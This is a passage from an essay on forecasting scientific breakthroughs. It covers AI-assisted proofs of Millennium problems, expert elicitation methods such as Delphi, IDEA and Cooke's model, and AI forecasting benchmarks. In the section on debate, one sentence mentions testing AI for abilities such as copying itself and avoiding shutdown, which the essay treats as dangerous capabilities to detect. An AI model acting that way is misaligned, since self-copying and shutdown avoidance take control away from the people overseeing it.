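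Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast more than anything else, although Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Finally, Mayland imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He might have believed too much hype, or assumed that problems hard for people must also be hard for machines. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

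### The two solutions of 2026

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere. Howlett (2026) wrote in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that experts had once called the problem centuries beyond their grasp. By June 2026, a run of breakthroughs had convinced some prominent mathematicians that a solution was near, though others questioned how much AI could help.

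OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found a flow that blows up. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours and the effort cost millions of dollars.

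The Riemann hypothesis was resolved ten weeks later. It implies that primes are spread about as evenly as if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error in estimating that number to roughly a million, apart from logarithmic factors.

AI had already made partial progress on the Riemann Hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had made significant progress on a related question. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that mathematicians had long known the zeros were less than 1/2 away from the line, and that AI then proved they were at most 3/8 away. On 20 November, Alpöge released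 a full proof, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified it.

Even the most recent forecasts were far too late. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters on LEAP gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus users expected a proof in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He cautions that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. Claude also guessed too low when asked about the chance of success within a 40-day window, giving 0.05% and calling anything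 above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

Hassabis's forecast came closest. OpenAI solved the problem he was thought to have in mind about two months after his later date, although he had predicted that his own company would succeed. This is some reason to listen to people who can see unreleased work, but one near miss cannot show that laboratory leaders are generally reliable.

### When does a solved problem count as solved?

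LEAP's forecasts are harder to score than these, because its question depends on what Clay reports. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), Clay can award a prize only if all of these conditions hold:

- A suitable refereed journal or other approved outlet has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world have generally accepted the solution.
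- The solution answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

Even if a journal had published OpenAI's solution on the day of the announcement, the earliest possible date for a prize would be September 2028. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, eight years after Grigori Perelman put his proof online. Clay can change its rules, but it defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026).

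A forecaster who gave 2% for 2027 may therefore have been right about the chance of a prize but wrong about the chance of a solution. But LEAP's question does not mention a prize. According to Murphy and colleagues, the answer is yes if there are credible reports by Clay that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution, and no otherwise. Mayland took this to mean that the solution must meet Clay's conditions for a prize, and many forecasters who gave low probabilities also relied on the two-year wait.

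FRI could accept statements Clay has already made as credible reports, or it could wait for Clay to finish its evaluation. On 11 September, Clay wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". On 4 December, it called the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of "enormous historic significance".

FRI's decision will largely determine how accurate the forecasts look. The table gives average Brier scores over the three deadlines, assuming throughout that the 2040 question resolves yes.

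| How the question resolves | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| Yes for all three deadlines | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| No for 2027, yes for 2030 and 2040 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| No for 2027 and 2030, yes for 2040 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The median expert's three forecasts could look much worse than guessing or very good, even though AI's achievement would be the same in either case.

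The two-year wait also makes it hard to infer what forecasters expected of AI. For Clay to award a prize by the end of 2030, a journal would have to publish the solution by the end of 2028. If a forecaster gave Clay a 50% chance of finishing its evaluation within two years of publication, a 20% forecast for 2030 would imply a 40% chance that somebody would publish a solution by the end of 2028. The median expert may therefore have expected more of AI than the 20% figure suggests. But anyone who ignored Clay's rules meant 20% as the chance of a solution by 2030. LEAP did not ask about the solution and the prize separately, so the medians mix both kinds of answer.

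A majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that nobody could have produced it without AI. A draft proof written without AI may complicate that judgment for the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared the draft, which is about 900 pages long, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. He says it still has many problems. If it succeeds, it would show that people could prove the hypothesis without AI, but not that they could have found Claude's argument.

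A similar but stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Alpöge guided Claude towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may never count. OpenAI's mathematicians directed its agents, so it is debatable whether the agents worked independently.

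The forecasts about the mathematics alone are therefore better evidence of experts' errors. Clay could not have awarded another prize by the end of 2026, so the superforecasters' 10% must have been mainly about whether somebody would find a solution. Tao's date also concerned the proof itself, as did the remark by Clay's president, which was proved wrong after 15 months. All three were too pessimistic. But while LEAP fixed its questions in advance, journalists picked out the two mathematicians' remarks because they were striking, so the remarks are not evidence of what mathematicians in general believed.

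### Why a long record of failure misled

In 2025 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success from the number of years without it, would have given a proof within the next five years a chance of

5 / (166 + 5 + 1) = 2.9%

Several LEAP panellists who gave low forecasts reasoned in the same way. They stressed that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years and that some had remained unsolved for more than a century.

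The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year, which was a poor assumption here because for almost all of those 166 years nobody had an AI system that could do research mathematics. OpenAI's run on Navier–Stokes illustrates how much the scale of effort has changed. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person. Nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's. But if AI put as much effective effort into the Riemann hypothesis in five years as people had in 166, the rule would give nearly 50% when applied to effort instead of years.

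The 3% was also for a narrower question than LEAP's, which allowed any of the six unsolved problems. If each had been open for 100 years, Laplace's rule would give each a 4.7% chance of being solved in the next five years. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one solution would be about 25%. This is slightly higher than the median expert's forecast for 2030, but it includes solutions found without AI.

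The number of successes, rather than this one proof, is the evidence that AI has raised the rate. Williams says that OpenAI resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, solved Navier–Stokes in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Forecasters could see most of this before November. At a dinner on the eve of Alpöge's announcement, somebody asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. Aaronson answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because AI had already proved the partial result about the zeros.

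### New principles or known methods on a larger scale

Whether experts misjudged the problems or misjudged AI depends partly on whether the proofs use new ideas or known ones. The evidence on Navier–Stokes points mostly towards known ideas. Before the announcement, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a programme for constructing blow-ups in fluid equations. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, credits the success to this programme and imagines Clay giving them the prize. Clay's rules allow for something like this, since they require it to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on insights that others had already published. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reported in September that Clay would consider this.

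Mathematicians also said in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) that they were not learning much from the solution. We would expect this if the agents had mainly applied known methods on an enormous scale. We might also expect it if the proof contained a new idea that nobody had extracted in the two weeks since its announcement.

Alpöge gives a more mixed account of the Riemann proof in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes. The proof derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov used functions with zeros repeated many times at the same point. Mathematicians can detect these repeated zeros in polynomials by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

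Alpöge proposed combining two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, including a new one that he calls shocking. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A sum over the numbers up to *X* needs about √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

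In Alpöge's account, the proof combines a known argument with recent ideas and with at least one surprising idea from Claude. That is closer to the new connection Tao expected than to a blind search. But Alpöge is describing his own discovery, made with his employer's product. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil and reconstruct them.

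If both proofs turn out to rely mainly on known methods, the low forecasters made Newcomb's mistake of underestimating what could be done with the means already available. If the proofs contain new principles, those forecasters were right that the problems needed them, but wrong to assume that AI could not supply a new concept or that finding one would take decades. According to Alpöge's timeline, the proof was completed 41 days after OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method.

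Either way, the low forecasters explicitly considered unknown principles and treated them as an obstacle, which made their forecasts too pessimistic. In the fault-tree experiments, by contrast, people neglected whatever was missing from a list. But the two proofs came ten weeks apart and both depended on the same recent improvement in AI's mathematical ability, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence of excessive pessimism than one proof would be.

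P versus NP should be a clearer test, because computer scientists have proved that several standard kinds of argument cannot settle it. Those proofs are much stronger evidence that a new method is necessary than a long record of failure would be. After the Riemann proof, traders on prediction markets raised their estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

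## Structured elicitation and other ways to correct expert forecasts

People who consult experts can make the forecasts less overconfident by choosing well how to word the questions, how to combine the answers and whose judgement to trust. But researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on questions whose answers somebody already knew or would soon learn. Technologies that depend on an undiscovered principle are harder to forecast, and several aids designed for them are still only proposals.

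### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, the organisers question a panel of experts in several rounds:

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons, usually without knowing who else is on the panel.
2. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons.
3. The experts reconsider and answer again. Most studies stop after two or three rounds.
4. The organisers report the mean or median of the last round.

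Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or persuasive member to dominate. Wintle and colleagues report that junior members are often reluctant to contradict senior ones in meetings, although seniority tends to be unrelated to accuracy.

They also describe a 2011 experiment in which Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong had 227 participants make estimates using different group methods. Delphi reduced the average error of people's initial estimates by 3.6 points. Nominal groups, whose members think alone before they talk, reduced it by 3.1, and prediction markets, whose members trade contracts on the answer, did about as well. Delphi and nominal groups were also more accurate than unstructured meetings. However, the participants were estimating quantities rather than forecasting technologies. The RAND panels of 1964 did use Delphi to forecast technologies, with little success, though nobody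 knows how the same experts would have done without it.

Delphi cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasts, cites an analysis of large technology Delphis in Germany (1993) and Austria (1998) in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower. A panel of only leading specialists might therefore converge on a date that is too early. Experts may also move towards the group's median without learning anything new, so the spread of their final answers can understate how uncertain they should be.

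IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate, adds a guided discussion and a stricter question format. Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ, and privately answer again. The organisers usually average the second answers with equal weights.

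People give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the organisers request, so their 90% ranges are far too narrow, but their 50% ranges are much less so. For this reason, experts choose their own confidence level, and the organisers can widen the ranges afterwards. Suppose an expert's best estimate for a technology is 2050, and the expert is 50% sure it will arrive between 2040 and 2070. To get an 80% range, the organisers can multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/50, which gives 2034 to 2082. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the organisers should multiply those distances by about 1.9 instead, which gives 2031 to 2088.

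In one test on natural resource management, 58 participants worked in eight groups. Six groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals in the second round, and combining all 58 people's judgments did no better than the average group. Wintle and colleagues, several of whom have helped test IDEA, say that discussion sometimes helps because people discover that they misread the question.

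A separate study of 211 teams found that discussion improved accuracy only when the more accurate members were already more confident. This may not be the case when a technology depends on an undiscovered principle. Nobody on the panel knows the principle, so there is little reason to expect the most confident members to be the most accurate.

### Calculating a score in Cooke's model

Roger Cooke published his classical model of expert judgement in 1991. It gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not.

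For each seed question, an expert usually states three quantiles, the values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would average 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins.

Suppose that one expert's true values fall 6, 4, 5 and 5 times in these bins. Write *p* for the expected share in a bin and *s* for the observed share. The relative information

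*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Observed | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 1 | 6 | 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) = 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 9 | 4 | 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.45) = −0.162 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 9 | 5 | 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45) = −0.147 |
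| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 5 | 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) = 0.402 |

The four terms add up to 0.63. With *N* questions, the test statistic is

2*NI* = 2 × 20 × 0.631 = 25.2

If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The chance of a value of 25.2 or more is then about 0.000014. Cooke uses this probability, the p-value, as the calibration score, so a higher score is better.

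An expert can get such a low score without being unusually bad. This expert's 90% ranges contained 9 of the 20 true values, or 45%, which is close to the usual result in studies of expert ranges. Underconfidence lowers the score much less than overconfidence does. If an expert's ranges were so wide that all 20 true values fell in the two middle bins, 10 in each, the score would be 0.24.

To discourage very wide ranges, the model also gives each expert an information score, which rises as the expert's ranges narrow. On a question with possible answers from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who gives 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. Halving the range here raises the information score by about half, whereas overconfidence can divide the calibration score by thousands.

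The organisers multiply each expert's two scores and scale the products so that the weights add up to 100%. The table shows a hypothetical panel of the first expert above and two others, in which the most overconfident expert has the highest information score.

| True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 5, 5 | 0.000014 | 2.0 | 0.000028 | 0.002% |
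| 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 68% |

The organisers also set a minimum calibration score and ignore any expert who scores below it. They choose the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. They then use the weights to combine the experts' probability distributions for the questions that nobody can yet answer.

Real panels produce differences just as extreme. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of Covid in English primary schools, tested 27 teachers on seven seed questions. Two had calibration scores of 0.18, while another scored about four in a billion. A person gets that score when the seven true values are all above or all below their ranges.

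### The evidence for weighting experts

Cooke, in the magazine Resources, summarises 49 studies from 2006 to 2018 in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. About 75% of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. This is strong evidence that experts are often badly calibrated, though some may have estimated consistently too high or too low instead of giving ranges that were too narrow.

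Some experts might have scored better than others only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the differences were all luck, the real panel's best expert would beat the best expert in 70% of the shuffled panels in about 15 of the 49 studies. This happened in 31 studies, a result that luck alone would produce less than twice in a million tries.

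In a study of food poisoning, the organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, while the average of the experts' best guesses was 553. Combining their distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90% range from 1 to 4,769, while weighting by performance gave a median of 230 and a range from 60 to 350. Cooke chose this example because it shows the method working well. Over all 580 seed questions, predictions missed by more than twice the true value 112 times when organisers averaged the best guesses, 60 times with equal weights and 48 times with performance weights. Most of the improvement came from combining whole distributions, and a smaller part from weighting the experts by performance.

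Wintle and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies, in 74% of which performance weights beat equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to comparisons that judge the weights by Cooke's own formula and on the same seed questions used to set them. When researchers set the weights using some seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better, though their calibration scores fell. This largely answers the objection about reusing questions, but it shows only that the weights carry over to other seed questions.

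### Seed questions and undiscovered principles

Seed questions usually concern facts that are much more readily available than those the organisers want forecast. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* (Colson, Megiddo and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews in late 2016 with experts from four European countries about antibiotic resistance in 2018, 2021 and 2026. The ten seed questions came from existing surveillance data. An expert who did well on them showed a good sense of how much resistance rates vary, but not necessarily of how likely someone was to discover a new kind of drug.

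Colson and colleagues also explain why they did not rely on past trends alone. An earlier statistical projection of resistance rates for 2013 was too high in 17 of 18 European countries, and in 11 of them the actual rate was below the projection's 95% range. Experts can consider changes that a trend leaves out, such as doctors prescribing an antibiotic less often after resistance rises. Experts can foresee this kind of change, so it is easier to allow for than a new principle.

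Cooke's early work found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field, which is why the model uses seed questions from that field. Performance on these questions, which concern known facts, may likewise not predict how well experts forecast discoveries. Seed questions can still identify experts who routinely give ranges that are too narrow, and such experts are unlikely to allow enough for a discovery. A good score is weaker evidence that an expert will allow enough for one, because the seed questions may not include a comparable surprise.

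Organisers could choose seed questions that are more like the forecasts. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but becomes known later. For feasibility forecasts, organisers might ask whether particular laboratory projects will meet their goals within two years, and include some that depend on a phenomenon nobody has yet demonstrated. They would need to ask many questions and wait for the answers. Suppose an expert gives such projects a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 15%. With 20 independent projects, organisers who treated four or more successes as a warning would catch the error only about 35% of the time. With 60 projects and a threshold of seven, they would catch it about 82% of the time.

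The projects would probably not be independent either, because one discovery could make several of them succeed. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that this dependence makes calibrated experts look miscalibrated. If an unexpected event moves many of the answers in the same direction, every expert gets those questions wrong at once, and the usual formula counts each miss as separate evidence. In Calleo's simulations, the formula wrongly rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%.

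Calleo's simplest correction replaces the number of questions with a smaller effective number. If the 20 seed questions in the worked example carry as much information as 10 independent ones, the test statistic falls to 12.6 and the calibration score rises from 0.000014 to 0.0055, about 400 times higher. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, even an unlimited number of questions can't carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

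A single discovery in the seed set could therefore ruin the scores of a whole panel, including experts who had given it a sensible probability. If the set contains no discoveries, the scores provide little evidence of how experts forecast them.

### Track records and long-run trust

Organisers can also judge experts by their earlier forecasts. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most direct evidence on whether such records help settle disputes about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with how worried they were about threats to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

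We therefore cannot yet use track records to decide whose view of the long-run risks to believe. The tournament found only that skilled forecasters hold a wide range of views. Short-run skill may still help with long-range forecasts, but the tournament could not test this because nobody knows the outcomes for 2100.

The measure of skill was also noisy. If chance accounts for 70% of the variation in short-run scores, and true skill has a correlation of 0.3 with views on long-run risk, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.3, or 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation needs to be about 0.15 to reach statistical significance, so the tournament could easily have missed a real relationship of that size.

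More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A single question like this can be strong evidence against a confident forecast but only weak evidence for it. If Bostrom has affirmed it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only about 9% more than the experts (0.99/0.91).

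### What debate changed

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on the chance that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about the risk. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

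The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may not have caused even the concerned group's small change. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they stayed so far apart. They disagreed mostly about what would happen after powerful AI was developed, not about whether it was feasible. Asked whether AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, the median sceptic gave a probability of 90% and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was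 2450.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so debate might change more minds in an ordinary group. But the experts' revised forecasts of computing power in the 2022 tournament suggest that agreement would not necessarily make the forecasts better.

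### Aids against overconfident pessimism

Researchers have tested several simple ways of reducing overconfidence. The results below come from Wintle and colleagues.

| Aid | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask people for reasons why their answer might be wrong | Better calibration |
| Ask separately for the lowest, highest and best estimates | Less overconfident ranges |
| Average two estimates from one person, who considers before the second why the first might be wrong | Accuracy improved by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 7 for averaging two people's estimates |
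| Tell people how often their earlier ranges contained the true value | Better later estimates of species abundance |
| Ask people to judge someone else's range instead of their own | Overconfidence fell by about 7 percentage points |

None of these tests involved an undiscovered principle. Asking separately for the low and high ends of a range is probably the easiest aid to apply to such principles, because it makes an expert consider different evidence for each end. The expert has to look for unexpected routes and obstacles when asked first what could make a technology arrive within ten years, and then what could delay it beyond a century. Wintle and colleagues recommend asking for both ends before the best estimate, since people who give the best estimate first tend to stay too close to it.

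Other experiments concern knowledge that a group has but fails to use. In one, groups had to choose the best of several job candidates, which required members to share information. Before discussion, 11% of people chose correctly. After discussion, 67% of the groups that had earlier practised debating a controversial law chose correctly, compared with 22% of those that had practised reaching agreement on the design of a poster. In similar experiments, groups did better when the organisers first encouraged them to think about how events might have turned out differently.

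These methods should help most with mistakes like Newcomb's, where someone else has the knowledge the forecaster lacks, provided the organisers have invited such a person. They should help least with mistakes like Rutherford's, where nobody has that knowledge.

Researchers have also proposed mixed panels for technology forecasts, in which technical experts and specialists in policy and technology adoption contribute in turn. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This is encouraging because experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but the wider ranges will be an improvement only if they contain the true values more often. The briefings also did not cover the science that might make a technology possible.

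The methods that most directly address undiscovered principles have been tested little or not at all on feasibility forecasts. One is to ask experts to imagine that the technology already exists and explain how somebody made it work. This prompts them to look for possible routes instead of the flaws they would look for if asked whether anyone could do it. But explaining how an event might happen can also make it seem more likely than it is. Organisers could reduce this bias by also asking the same experts to imagine that the technology still doesn't exist in 2100 and explain why.

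A review of five studies found that groups made better decisions when a devil's advocate attacked the prevailing plan than when they followed expert advice alone. When people developed a rival plan from opposite assumptions and debated the two, the benefit was smaller and could have been due to chance. Imagining a successful route to a technology is more like building a rival plan, so it may help less than having critics look for gaps in an expert's argument that the technology is impossible.

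Another proposal is to add a branch for routes that nobody has listed. The fault-tree experiments suggest that this will not be enough on its own, since people who had such a branch still assigned it far too little probability. Organisers could instead set the branch's probability from how often past lists proved incomplete, but no standard collection of such cases exists.

Comparing lists from two separate panels could help estimate how many routes both have missed. Suppose one panel lists 12 routes, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second panel found 8 of the first panel's 12, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all the routes, there are about 15 in total (10 ÷ 2/3). Together the lists contain 14, so about one is missing. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many faults their inspectors overlooked. It works only for routes that the panels could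 have found, so two panels with identical lists might still both miss an undiscovered principle.

### AI systems as feasibility forecasters

AI systems can read far more research than a human panel, and by 2026 they had nearly caught up with skilled people on short-range forecasts. In Metaculus tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The summer 2026 lead was statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

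Metaculus explains in its report on the spring tournament that the score for a yes-or-no event that happens is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. A lead of 20 points therefore means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a lead of 0.26 means about 0.3% more. The questions resolve within months; one in the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

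The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July 2026 from a different set of questions. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, reporting that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, but it acknowledges that the sample is small. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

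AI did much worse at forecasting scientific advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. They scored each model on events that occurred after its training data ended. The most accurate model was right 52.6% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

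The models were also overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.31 on these feasibility questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of forecasts with similar stated confidence, with larger groups given more weight. A model that was always 75% confident but right only half the time would have an error of 0.25.

The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.4, was much better at recognising how an advance would happen. Given four possible approaches, it chose the one researchers had actually used 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did less well when it had to propose an approach itself: its proposals were often technically plausible, but they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the real method.

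The wording of the questions may explain some of the poor results on feasibility. Wu and colleagues turned real findings into questions whose correct answer was "yes" and altered versions of those findings into questions whose correct answer was "no". One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a particular kind of compound strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 reasonably but wrongly answered "no" because such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. Questions about whether a whole technology is feasible are usually much broader.

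On 100 events in AI research, however, people answered 73% of the feasibility questions correctly, while GPT-4o, given the same evidence, answered 52.5% correctly. The researchers told participants to skip any event they recognised, but a few may have remembered a result without realising it. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time of the study, and companies have since released models stronger than any in the study.

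All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. Part of this delay comes from the choice of events, because Wu and colleagues tested dates only for advances that had already happened. Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and a forecaster correctly gives a median of five years. If researchers test only the technologies that arrive in the first two years, these will take one year on average, and the correct forecast will look four years late. We therefore can't tell from Wu and colleagues' result how much of the delay was overconfident pessimism.

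Given the models' different strengths, expert panels might make limited use of them. Panels could use them to find routes that the experts have not listed and to help judge which look most promising, while the probabilities come from people and base rates. Nobody has yet tested whether this makes feasibility forecasts more accurate.
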